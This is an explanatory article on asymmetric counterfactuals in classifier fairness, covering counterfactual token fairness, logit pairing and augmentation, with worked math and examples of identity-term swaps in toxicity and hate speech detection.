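# Asymmetric counterfactuals in bias mitigation: when swapping an identity term should change a classifier's output

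## How swapping identity terms is used to measure and reduce bias

A toxicity classifier gives a comment a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it abusive. A hate speech classifier does the same for attacks on people based on a protected characteristic such as religion, sex or race. Websites typically remove, hide or send to a moderator any comment that scores above a chosen threshold. Some classifiers of both kinds are known to react to the mere mention of a group. Researchers test for this by replacing the identity term in a sentence (a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women") with another and comparing the two scores. If they differ, developers can retrain the classifier until the scores match.

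Many sentences clearly should receive the same score after an identity term is swapped. In others, the swap changes what the sentence says or does, so the two versions may deserve different scores. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) named these cases asymmetric counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Whether a classifier should treat two versions alike therefore depends on the sentence, but the basic methods include no step to check this.

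### How a classifier learns to penalise a name

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or non-toxic, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader would probably leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

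The cause lay in the word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out test set were toxic, and if that share holds for the whole collection, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments containing "gay" that raters had marked as toxic:

$$\Pr(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

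The same calculation gives roughly 0.19 for "Muslim" and 0.09, close to the average, for "atheist". When the training data contain "gay" mostly in insults, with few harmless uses, training applies almost no penalty to a network for treating the word itself as evidence of abuse.

Dixon and colleagues called the result unintended bias, which a model has if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguished this from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss being gay, but if the site uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, it may publish comments about being gay sooner.

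To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, instead of swapping terms. They chose passages containing the worst-affected terms, and added enough for the toxic share for each term to match the share in the whole dataset. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that a classifier wrongly flags. The spread in this rate between terms fell by about 29%, while adding the same amount of randomly chosen article text did not reduce it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Much of the bias remained, though, and balancing the counts does not guarantee an unbiased result for any particular sentence.

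### Measuring the effect of a swap

Garg and colleagues compared scores for individual sentences. Their baseline network, trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Jigsaw's public scoring service, the Perspective API, had shown a milder form of this problem after its launch. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, a guide to one of Google's software libraries, reports scores of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man".

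The general idea of counterfactual fairness comes from causal inference, where Kusner and colleagues asked in 2017 how a prediction about a person would change had that person belonged to another group. Garg and colleagues took a narrower version that is much easier to carry out, since only the words of the text change. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's score for a text *x*, and let Φ(*x*) be the set of texts made from *x* by swapping its identity term for each of the others on a fixed list. The classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness (CTF) if, for some small tolerance ε,

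$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

Real classifiers rarely pass or fail this cleanly, so the usual figure is the CTF gap, the average absolute difference between a text's score and the scores of its swapped versions:

$$\text{CTF gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The gap for a dataset is the mean of this quantity over all texts that have at least one swapped version.

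Suppose the list has three terms, "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". "Some people are gay" then has two swapped versions. The baseline's score for the "Muslim" version was 0.46, which differs from its score for the original sentence by 0.52. The difference for the "straight" version is 0.96, so the mean difference is 0.74.

| Sentence | Baseline score | Differences from its two swapped versions | CTF gap |
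|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.96 and 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.44 | 0.48 |

The gap over the three sentences is 0.64, which is an extreme case. The same baseline had a gap of 0.140 on real non-toxic comments from another internet forum, with 35 identity terms. Garg and colleagues used only comments of ten words or fewer, because swaps in longer ones more often produce nonsense.

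A cruder measure, the flip rate, counts how often a swap changes the decision rather than the score. With a threshold of 0.5, swapping "gay" for either of the other terms changes the decision from toxic to non-toxic, but swapping "straight" for "Muslim" does not change it, even though the score rises by 0.44.

Neither formula includes the correct label, so a classifier that returned 0.5 for every text would have a CTF gap of zero. The gap measures only consistency, and anyone who uses it has to check accuracy separately.

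### Equal outputs and equal error rates

An older standard does use the labels. Equality of odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires the same true positive rate (the share of toxic comments that a classifier flags) and the same true negative rate (the share of non-toxic comments that it lets pass) for comments about every group. For any two identity terms *a* and *a′*:

$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{toxic}, a) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{toxic}, a')$$

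$$\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{non-toxic}, a) = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{non-toxic}, a')$$

This requirement applies to averages over comments that people actually wrote, whereas CTF compares each comment with altered copies that perhaps nobody would write. Garg and colleagues pointed out that a classifier can meet one standard and fail the other completely. An invented test set of four comments shows how.

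| Comment | Right label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| My gay neighbours got married | non-toxic | pass | pass |
| Gay weddings make me sick | toxic | flag | flag |
| My Muslim neighbours are fasting | non-toxic | pass | flag |
| Muslim fasts make me sick | toxic | flag | flag |

Classifier A is right every time, so both rates equal 1 for both groups and equality of odds holds. But A violates CTF if it flags "My Muslim neighbours got married", which is the first comment with its identity term swapped. Equality of odds cannot detect this violation, because no comment in the data mentions both Muslims and marriage. Classifier B ignores identity terms and flags anything about sickness or fasting, so its output never changes under a swap and its CTF gap is zero. However, its true negative rate is 1 for comments about gay people and 0 for comments about Muslims.

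The two standards are more closely related when every group appears in the same contexts. Dixon and colleagues built such a test by inserting a wide range of identity terms into templates like "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Each template keeps the same label whichever term is inserted, so a classifier with identical outputs across swaps must also have identical error rates across groups. Equal error rates don't guarantee identical outputs, however, because a classifier can make the same number of mistakes for two groups but on different templates.

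### The classifiers of 2026

These scores came from small convolutional networks and are now only of historical interest as measurements of toxicity classifiers. The Perspective API will also close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, with no direct help for users who must move to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the API, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

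Hartmann and colleagues list alternatives including Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that take the moderation policy as part of their prompt. Large platforms are also moving to language models. Meta said in June 2026 that AI handled half of its content review and that it wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

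Swap tests on four current language models show that over-flagging of harmless mentions, the problem that started this research, has receded, and that for women the remaining error is missed hate speech. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech classifiers, filled each with the names of seven groups, and ran them through the models in September 2026. When the surrounding words were identical, differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared, but differences in misses remained. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

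The pairwise requirement was written for older networks but is now applied to language models. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to define fairness for a language model's answers, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) introduces training objectives to enforce it.

### Three ways to train for equal outputs

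Garg and colleagues compared three remedies, each of which needs a list of identity terms drawn up in advance.

Blindness is the simplest method. A program replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the text, both in training and in use. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are Muslim" become the same string, so they get the same score. The method cannot handle pairs like "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", because "church" and "temple" still reveal the group, and it does nothing for terms missing from the list. It also treats the correct label for every text as independent of which group the text names.

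Counterfactual augmentation leaves identity terms visible and changes the training data. For a labelled comment, a program generates copies with the identity term swapped, gives them the original's label, and adds them to the training set. If a rater marked "Some people are gay" as non-toxic, the classifier also trains on "Some people are straight" with the same label. A toxic comment about Muslims produces copies about Christians and Jews that are also labelled toxic. The assumption that a swap preserves the correct label is most explicit in this method, because the program labels every copy without a rater reading it.

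Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) changes the training objective instead. A classifier first computes a raw score, the logit *g*(*x*), and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, so that *f*(*x*) = σ(*g*(*x*)). CLP adds a penalty on the difference in logits between each training text and its swapped versions:

$$L = \sum_{x \in X} \left[ J(f(x), y) + \frac{\lambda}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |g(x) - g(x')| \right]$$

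The first term in the brackets is the ordinary classification loss *J*, which grows as the score for a text *x* in the training set *X* departs from its label *y*. The second is the average logit difference between the text and its swapped versions, multiplied by λ, which sets the weight of that difference relative to classification error. To save computation, Garg and colleagues drew one swapped version at random for each text during training.

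In the three-term example, scores of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.46 correspond to logits of about 3.9, −3.9 and −0.2. The logit for "Some people are gay" differs from the other two by 7.8 and 4.1, so the expected penalty is about 5.9 at λ = 1, compared with a classification loss of 3.9 if *J* is the usual cross-entropy. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the logits together at any level, high or low, and the classification loss determines that level.

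CLP never assigns a label to the swapped text. *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (Radharapu, 2023), which announced a ready-made version for Google's TensorFlow library, presented the technique's ability to work on unlabelled data as an advantage. CLP still makes the assumption in a weaker form, because pulling two scores together makes sense only if the correct scores are the same. λ determines how hard the training pulls.

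The remedies had quite different effects on the five sentences that Garg and colleagues reported:

| Score for "Some people are …" | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

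Blindness gave the first four sentences the same score of 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag all four even though they are harmless. ("Christian" was not on the training list, so the placeholder did not replace it.) Augmentation left most of the difference in scores between "gay" and "straight", and on real non-toxic comments it only reduced the CTF gap from 0.140 to 0.127. CLP gave all five sentences nearly the same low score.

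Error rates still differed between groups even when swapping identity terms left the output unchanged. Under blindness, the average difference between groups in true negative rate fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the difference in true positive rate rose from 0.082 to 0.114.

In their basic form all three remedies rest on one assumption. Write *y\**(*x*) for the label that *x* ought to have. Each method then takes it that

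$$y^*(x') = y^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

so that no swap on the list ever changes the right answer. For "Some people are gay" this is true of every term in the table. But the program that builds Φ(*x*) works from a list of words, and it produces a swapped version of any sentence containing one of them, whatever that sentence means.

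## What makes a swapped pair asymmetric

Garg and colleagues used the sentences "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" to show that this assumption can fail. People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one, so readers are more likely to find the first sentence toxic. The swapped sentence makes sense but need not deserve the same score, which makes it an asymmetric counterfactual. Garg and colleagues also expected asymmetry when a comment draws on a stereotype about one group or attacks an especially vulnerable one.

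### Change of meaning and change of label

This definition does not provide a way to recognise an asymmetric pair. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) proposed that a swap is asymmetric if it drastically changes the text's meaning. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), they asked for swaps that lead to the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophical work on counterfactuals, which considers the smallest change to the actual world that would make a supposition true.

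The size of the change is a poor guide, though. Every swap changes what a sentence says. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are Muslim" are about different people, yet neither is toxic. What matters is whether the swap changes something that the label depends on. Let *h*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) stand for the features of a text that count under the labelling rules of a task *T*. For toxicity these would include insults, threats and expressions of contempt. The right label is then a function *r*<sub>T</sub> of those features alone:

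$$y^*_T(x) = r_T(h_T(x))$$

A well-formed swapped version *x′* is asymmetric for *T* if

$$r_T(h_T(x')) \neq r_T(h_T(x))$$

A swap can therefore alter much of a sentence's meaning and still be symmetric.

Because CTF compares scores, the labels in this definition should be as fine-grained as scores. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) uses Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that records the share of raters who found each one toxic. The paper counts a comment as toxic if that share is above one half. If 90% of raters find one version of a comment toxic and 60% find the other toxic, both count as toxic, but a classifier that gives them equal scores is wrong about at least one.

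Asymmetry also has a direction. Dorner and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a moderator could fairly delete one of two comments and keep the other. Two of the four possible answers were one-way. Under one, a moderator who deleted the first comment should also delete the second, but could delete the second and keep the first. Under the other, the two comments were reversed.

Meaning and label can vary separately, and Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, rated them separately. They asked whether a rewritten comment deserved the original's label, and they scored similarity of meaning from 0 to 4. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" still earned a 3, so naming a different group did not in itself count as a large change. Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, shown here for toxicity:

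| | Right label stays the same | Right label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the meaning stays the same** | "Some people are gay" / "Some people are straight" | None, if the policy treats all groups alike |
| **Rest of the meaning changes** | A wish that all gay people die of AIDS / that all Muslims do | "That's so gay" / "That's so straight" |

The lower-left example adapts one from *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of hate speech and how to answer it. A wish that all LGBT people die of AIDS implies that they all carry the disease. Changing the target to Muslims removes that implication but leaves a wish for mass death, which is enough to justify the label.

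The upper-right cell is empty as long as the rules consider only what a comment says about people or does to them, because changing only the group's name changes neither. A policy that protected women more than men would fill the cell, because "I hate women" and "I hate men" could then deserve different labels. Whether a group's vulnerability should count this way is a separate question.

### Five sources of asymmetry

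In "That's so gay", the word "gay" can express general disapproval without referring to anyone's sexual orientation, and "straight" has no such use. Dorner and colleagues give a similar example with terms for different kinds of group. "I don't like this movie. It is so old" may be harmless, while the version that ends in "so gay" is clearly toxic. Slurs are the extreme case, since the word itself is an insult. Fryer and colleagues left toxic comments out of their data because many were toxic only due to a slur, and replacing it often made them harmless. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, dropped slurs from a swap test because slurs for different groups may not be equally hateful. They kept sentences such as "I hate immigrants", where they assumed the choice of group made no difference.

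Stereotypes depend on what readers already associate with a group. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the example of terrorism, which people stereotypically associate with Muslims but not usually with Jews. Similarly, the invented comment "A Muslim just got on my flight, say your prayers" leads readers to think of a terrorist. If "Methodist" replaces "Muslim", readers have no such stereotype to draw on, and the comment becomes an odd joke.

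A sentence can also presuppose something that fits only some groups. The 2021 paper by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gives the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the post hateful, but replacing it with "women" does not, because "go back" presupposes that the group came from somewhere else. The presupposition can be false as long as readers associate it with the group. Many Mexican Americans have never lived outside the United States, and treating them as foreigners is part of the insult.

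"Black power" and "white power" differ by one word, but readers recognise each as a fixed phrase with its own history. The first was a slogan of the movement for Black self-determination in 1960s America, and the second is a white supremacist slogan. Garg and colleagues noted that changing "black power" to "white power" is more likely to make a harmless comment toxic.

Sometimes a swap changes only the tone. Dorner and colleagues give the example "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" The question sounds familiar and friendly, but replacing "boys" with "Hindus" singles out the listeners' religion in a question that has nothing to do with religion, and it can sound mocking. Annotators often did not think it was unfair to treat the two sentences in such pairs differently.

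### Swaps that fail in other ways

A swapped pair can be useless for a fairness test without being asymmetric, because the swap itself may be invalid. Dorner and colleagues found that word replacement had turned "white house" into "black house". The phrase no longer concerns a social group, so the pair should be discarded whatever its labels. In another comment, replacement had made Barack Obama "white". That version is well formed and still about race, but it is false, and most annotators did not think it had to be treated like the original. Being false does not by itself make a statement toxic, so the annotators may have been judging accuracy as well as offence.

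Other swaps leave clues to the original group, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church". The pair is symmetric because the new sentence is just as harmless, but it is also unusual, so the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of changing the religion. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) proposes swapping linked terms together, so that "church" becomes "temple" when "Christ" becomes "Vishnu". Fryer and colleagues used a language model to rewrite whole comments, and it changed a remark about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes.

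Making swapped sentences more realistic does not guarantee that the original label still fits. One of Lohia's examples changes "Who would read a book by a woman" into the same question about a man. The original repeats an old slight against women writers that has no comparable counterpart for men. Lohia's method still copies the original's label to swapped versions before retraining. It can also replace ordinary words with their opposites, so that "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman" and keeps the same label.

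Majority groups pose a different difficulty because people seldom name them. Fryer and colleagues point out that people write "transgender athletes" but just "athletes" for everyone else. Swapping "transgender" for "cisgender" produces "cisgender athletes", which still brings transgender issues to mind. A classifier that penalises that whole subject may give both versions the same high score, leaving the CTF gap close to zero despite the bias.

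### One pair, three tasks

Since the relevant features and the labelling rules belong to a task, the same pair can be asymmetric for one classifier and symmetric for another. Take the invented comments "Black power forever!" and "White power forever!":

| Task | "Black power forever!" | "White power forever!" | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | non-toxic | toxic | asymmetric |
| Sentiment (positive or negative) | positive | positive | symmetric |
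| Topic (politics, sport or health) | politics | politics | symmetric |

Sentiment depends only on whether the writer approves of something, and both writers do, so the pair is symmetric. For topic, symmetry depends on how fine the categories are. If civil rights and white supremacy were separate topics, the pair would be asymmetric again. Even equally harmless sentences like "My Muslim neighbours are fasting" and "My Jewish neighbours are fasting" need different labels if the task is to identify the religion.

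Swapping an identity term can change a sentence's sentiment. "That's so gay" is a complaint, whereas "That's so straight" could be praise, criticism or plain description. This pair is a counterexample to the claim by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2021) that identity terms play no special role in sentiment analysis. Garg and colleagues also expected asymmetric pairs in sentiment classification, though perhaps without the clear split between labels that they expected for toxicity.

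A pair can also be asymmetric for one task but not for a closely related one. The post about Mexicans is hate speech and the version about women is not, but a reader could reasonably call both toxic because they contain the same obscenity. Outside moderation, Dorner and colleagues observe that two biographies identical except for gender may count as similar in a professional setting but not in online dating.

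### How hateful language differs between groups

Asymmetric pairs would probably be rare if hate speech against different groups differed only in the group's name. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested whether it differs in other ways, using English-language datasets whose annotators had recorded the group under attack. They built a collection of texts for each of ten groups, trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on the others. The F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most hateful texts and raises few false alarms, often fell from above 70 out of 100 on the group used in training to below 40 on other groups.

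The kind of group mattered most, and whether it was socially dominant or marginalised mattered less. Classifiers did better when the new group was of the same kind, such as another ethnic group. They did particularly badly when they moved from groups defined by race or religion to groups defined by gender and sexuality.

Some of the words most typical of each collection fit the sources of asymmetry described above, including "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, "oven" and "gas" for Jews, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. But most were names and slurs for the groups, so part of the drop in F1 may come from unfamiliar names rather than different accusations. The drop also does not measure how often a swap changes the correct label.

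Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract stereotypes from test sentences that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written. Some stereotypes appeared for only one group, such as "terrorists" for Muslims and "crime and violence" for Black people. Others were shared, such as "drain on the economy" for both immigrants and disabled people. Asymmetry therefore depends on the swap as well as the sentence. For example, a sentence that hints at the cost of supporting immigrants might keep its label when the target becomes disabled people but lose it when the target becomes Methodists. Because a language model wrote the test sentences, they may not reflect how often people use each stereotype.

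Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, found similar differences in 3,323 hateful comments from Singapore-focused pages on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube in 2025. The comments mostly presented migrants as an economic threat, nationals of mainland China as a danger to safety, and religious groups as a religious threat. A language model assigned these categories, and human review of 30 comments found full agreement in 83% of cases.

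In the English, Chinese and Malay comments, the choice of target varied more between languages than the type of threat did. The association with language was 0.25 for targets and 0.15 for threats, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. This fits Garg and colleagues' view that the degree and direction of asymmetry depend on the audience's cultural sensitivities. A list of asymmetric pairs drawn up for American English would need checking before being used elsewhere.

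### Transferred stereotypes and reclaimed slurs

Despite these findings, a sentence containing a stereotype about one group can be symmetric under the definition based on labels. "All Jews are terrorists" is not a common stereotype, but like "All Muslims are terrorists" it accuses every member of a religious group of violence. An ordinary hate speech policy would prohibit both, so the pair is symmetric. In their 2020 paper, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues came close to treating every sentence containing a stereotype as asymmetric, suggesting that developers might not want to swap "Muslim" for "Jew" in a hateful sentence about terrorism.

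In the invented comment about the flight, by contrast, the accusation disappeared with the word "Muslim". *Deconstructing Stereotypes* draws this distinction between messages that state a stereotype and messages that only invoke it. A swap transfers a stated accusation to the new group, but usually removes one that readers have to supply themselves. The 2020 paper also acknowledges that stereotyped content is not always hateful, and some pairs are symmetric because neither version deserves the label.

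Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship, are a harder test. The *HateCheck* (2020) test suite includes them as a separate category of non-hateful examples, and members of the relevant groups judged all of these examples valid and realistic.

Real posts are less clear. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) selected 300 posts containing a slur for Black people, gay people or women, and had 21 members of the targeted communities annotate them. The annotators said how each slur was used and whether they would report the post, both if its author belonged to the group and if not. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the slur against women. Agreement was low even though the annotators were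 a fairly uniform group. They came from networks for AI researchers, so they do not represent their communities as a whole.

Labels can also depend on the annotator's background. *Variationist* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing variation in language data, reports that a reclaimed form of the n-word was less closely associated with the "hateful" label among Black annotators than among most others.

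The definition can cover reclaimed slurs if the right label, written *y\**<sub>T</sub>(*x*, *c*), depends on both the text *x* and a context *c* that includes the speaker's identity. Suppose a straight Black man greets a friend with the n-word and a program replaces it with a slur for gay people. He belongs to the group targeted by the first slur but not the second, so the swap can change the right label even though he means both greetings kindly. If members of a group disagree as much as these annotators did, it makes more sense to compare the share who would object to each version than to look for one correct label.

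A classifier that receives only the text cannot identify the speaker, and current systems handle these cases poorly. Two hate speech classifiers flagged 8% and 31% of the examples in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of harmless queer slang. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) ran the same 300 posts through four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and the Perspective API, and no system reliably matched the community's judgement. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

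## Why equal outputs should not be enforced on asymmetric pairs

Even when everyone agrees that a swapped pair is asymmetric, a developer might still want equal outputs for it. Training for equal outputs reduces false alarms on harmless sentences, and a few wrong answers elsewhere may seem an acceptable price. Garg and colleagues warned against this because requiring equal predictions on asymmetric pairs can harm the more vulnerable group. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues agreed that fairness does not call for equal predictions on every swapped version of a stereotyped sentence. Neither paper develops the point at length, but the argument seems to be this:

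1. The right label for a text depends on what the text conveys.
2. Some swaps change what a text conveys enough to change the right label.
3. A classifier that gives both versions of such a pair the same output is wrong about at least one of them.
4. The error tends to fall on the group that the stereotype or slur targets.

Developers should therefore not enforce equal outputs on asymmetric pairs. Premises 1 to 3 are about accuracy, and premise 4 turns the argument into one about fairness. The conclusion also assumes, though neither paper says so, that exempting these pairs does not cause worse errors than it prevents.

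### Whether the label depends only on what a text conveys

Premise 1 is clearly true of a task like topic classification. It is less clearly true of moderation, because platforms remove comments to prevent harm, and the harm can depend on things outside the comment, such as how often its target has already heard the same insult. "I despise gay people" and "I despise straight people" express the same attitude towards two groups, but someone who thinks the first does more harm may want moderators to treat it more severely.

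A weaker premise, that the right label is whatever the task's rules assign to the text, avoids the problem. Those rules may consider only the text's meaning or also the harm it does. The rest of the argument holds in both cases, but the two kinds of rule produce very different lists of asymmetric pairs.

### Banning every stereotype

One objection to premise 2 is that asymmetric pairs would seem to disappear if a platform removed all stereotyping, whichever group a comment names. The objection holds for most accusations that a comment states outright, because the comment still makes the accusation after the identity term is swapped.

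Enforcing equal outputs does not work when readers have to supply the stereotype themselves, as in a joke about a Muslim boarding a flight. A ban on stereotypes does not cover the same joke about a Methodist, so a platform that treated the two alike would have to delete a harmless joke or leave up a harmful one. The ban also does not help with "That's so gay", which is an insult but not a stereotype.

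Even an explicit accusation can form an asymmetric pair when the group is swapped. "Jews control the media" repeats an old conspiracy theory, whereas "Methodists control the media" would puzzle most readers. A stereotype is a widely shared belief about a group, so the same claim can be a stereotype about one group and merely false about another. A ban on all stereotyping would make asymmetric pairs rarer but would not eliminate them.

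### The cost of equal scores

If a classifier gives the same score *p* to a toxic text *x* (label 1) and its non-toxic counterfactual *x′* (label 0), it will misclassify one of them at any threshold. It wrongly flags *x′* if *p* reaches the threshold and wrongly passes *x* otherwise. A classifier that can score the texts differently could get both right.

CTF permits a small difference between the scores, so a classifier could satisfy it and still label the two comments in an asymmetric pair differently. For example, a threshold of 0.5 separates scores as close as 0.52 and 0.48. But a site normally applies one threshold to every comment, so this would work only if the two scores in every asymmetric pair fell on opposite sides of that threshold.

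The same cost appears in the training loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the right label. With a shared score, the combined loss for the pair is

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p) = -\ln[p(1-p)] \ge -\ln\tfrac{1}{4} = 2\ln 2 \approx 1.386$$

because *p*(1 − *p*) is never greater than 1/4, its value at *p* = 0.5. Without the constraint, the loss can come as close to zero as the classifier's flexibility allows. A tolerance of ε lowers the minimum to 2 ln 2 − 2 ln(1 + ε), which is still about 1.20 for ε = 0.1. For a symmetric pair, by contrast, equality costs nothing, since both scores can approach the one right label.

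CLP does not demand equality but adds a penalty for differences. To see its effect on the asymmetric pair, suppose that raters labelled both texts, that the classifier can score each one independently, and that the penalty counts once for the pair. Writing *a* for the logit of *x* and *b* for the logit of *x′*, the total loss is

$$L(a,b) = -\ln \sigma(a) - \ln(1-\sigma(b)) + \lambda|a-b|$$

As long as *a* is greater than *b*, its derivatives are

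$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sigma(a) - 1 + \lambda \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sigma(b) - \lambda$$

Both derivatives are zero when the toxic text scores 1 − λ and the harmless one scores λ. This solution keeps *a* above *b* only if λ is less than 0.5. When λ is 0.5 or more, separating the logits increases the penalty by at least as much as it reduces the classification loss, so the best logits are equal. The earlier calculation gives 0.5 as the best shared score. Because *L* is convex, it has no other minimum.

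| λ | Score for the toxic text | Score for the harmless text | Classification loss | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

At λ = 0.2 a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two texts, but a site that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would miss the toxic one. At λ = 1 no threshold can separate them. Garg and colleagues tested values of 0.05, 1 and 5, so two of their three settings are above the value at which the scores become equal. Their formula adds a penalty for every training text, so if both versions are in the training set and each is the other's only swapped version, the penalty counts twice and the scores become equal at λ = 0.25.

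The same calculation applies when labels record the share of raters who found a text toxic. If the shares for the two versions are *q* and *q′*, with *q* the larger, the best scores are *q* − λ and *q′* + λ, and they become equal once λ reaches half the difference between the shares. If 90% of raters find one version toxic and 60% find the other toxic, λ = 0.15 is enough to give both a score of 0.75. CLP therefore removes small differences at values of λ that would only shrink larger ones.

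A real network's scores will differ from these because texts that share words also share parameters, so the network cannot score them independently. Real datasets also rarely contain both versions of a text. If raters labelled only the toxic version, training with CLP can bring the loss close to zero by raising both scores towards 1. The harmless version then gets a wrong score that the pair's loss does not penalize.

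Counterfactual augmentation has a similar effect. If both versions are in the training data, swapping the identity term in each produces a copy of the other with the wrong label. Each text then appears once as toxic and once as non-toxic, so the best score for both is again 0.5.

### Which group bears the error

If a classifier gives both comments in an asymmetric pair the same output, it either misses an attack, which harms the group under attack, or flags a harmless comment that mentions another group. Premise 4 is about which error is more likely, which depends on the value of the shared score.

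Suppose raters labelled all *n* versions of a sentence and found only one toxic. If the classifier must give every version the same score, the score that minimises the loss is 1/*n*, or about 0.03 with 35 identity terms, so the toxic version would go unflagged at any ordinary threshold. But this assumes labels for sentences that people seldom write. In a dataset of real comments, a stereotype about Muslims is more likely to appear with the word "Muslim" than with "Methodist". The shared score could then be high, and the classifier would wrongly flag the version about Methodists.

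The limited evidence available supports premise 4. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, classifiers with smaller CTF gaps caught fewer toxic comments. Under the strongest penalty, the classifier no longer caught 83 toxic comments, and one author judged that 27 of them had asymmetric counterparts.

False alarms can also harm a marginalised group by silencing its members. In *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) described a post by Leslie Mac, who ran a fundraising service for Black liberation. She told "white folks" that their silence about public racism was violence. Facebook locked her out, then apologised and restored her account after press coverage. The same words addressed to "Black folks" could seem to blame people for the racism they suffer. If a classifier learned to flag that version and had to give both versions the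 same score, it would flag Mac's post too.

Premise 4 therefore usually holds, but it has exceptions. When a stereotype targets a dominant group, a missed attack harms that group, so the argument from fairness is weaker. The classifier is still wrong about one of the texts.

### Whether exemptions let the bias back in

Exempting asymmetric pairs could also preserve the bias that equal-output training was meant to remove. A developer whose classifier flags "Some people are gay" but not "Some people are straight" could call the pair asymmetric and exempt it. Raters' labels cannot fully settle whether a pair is asymmetric, because raters may share the bias.

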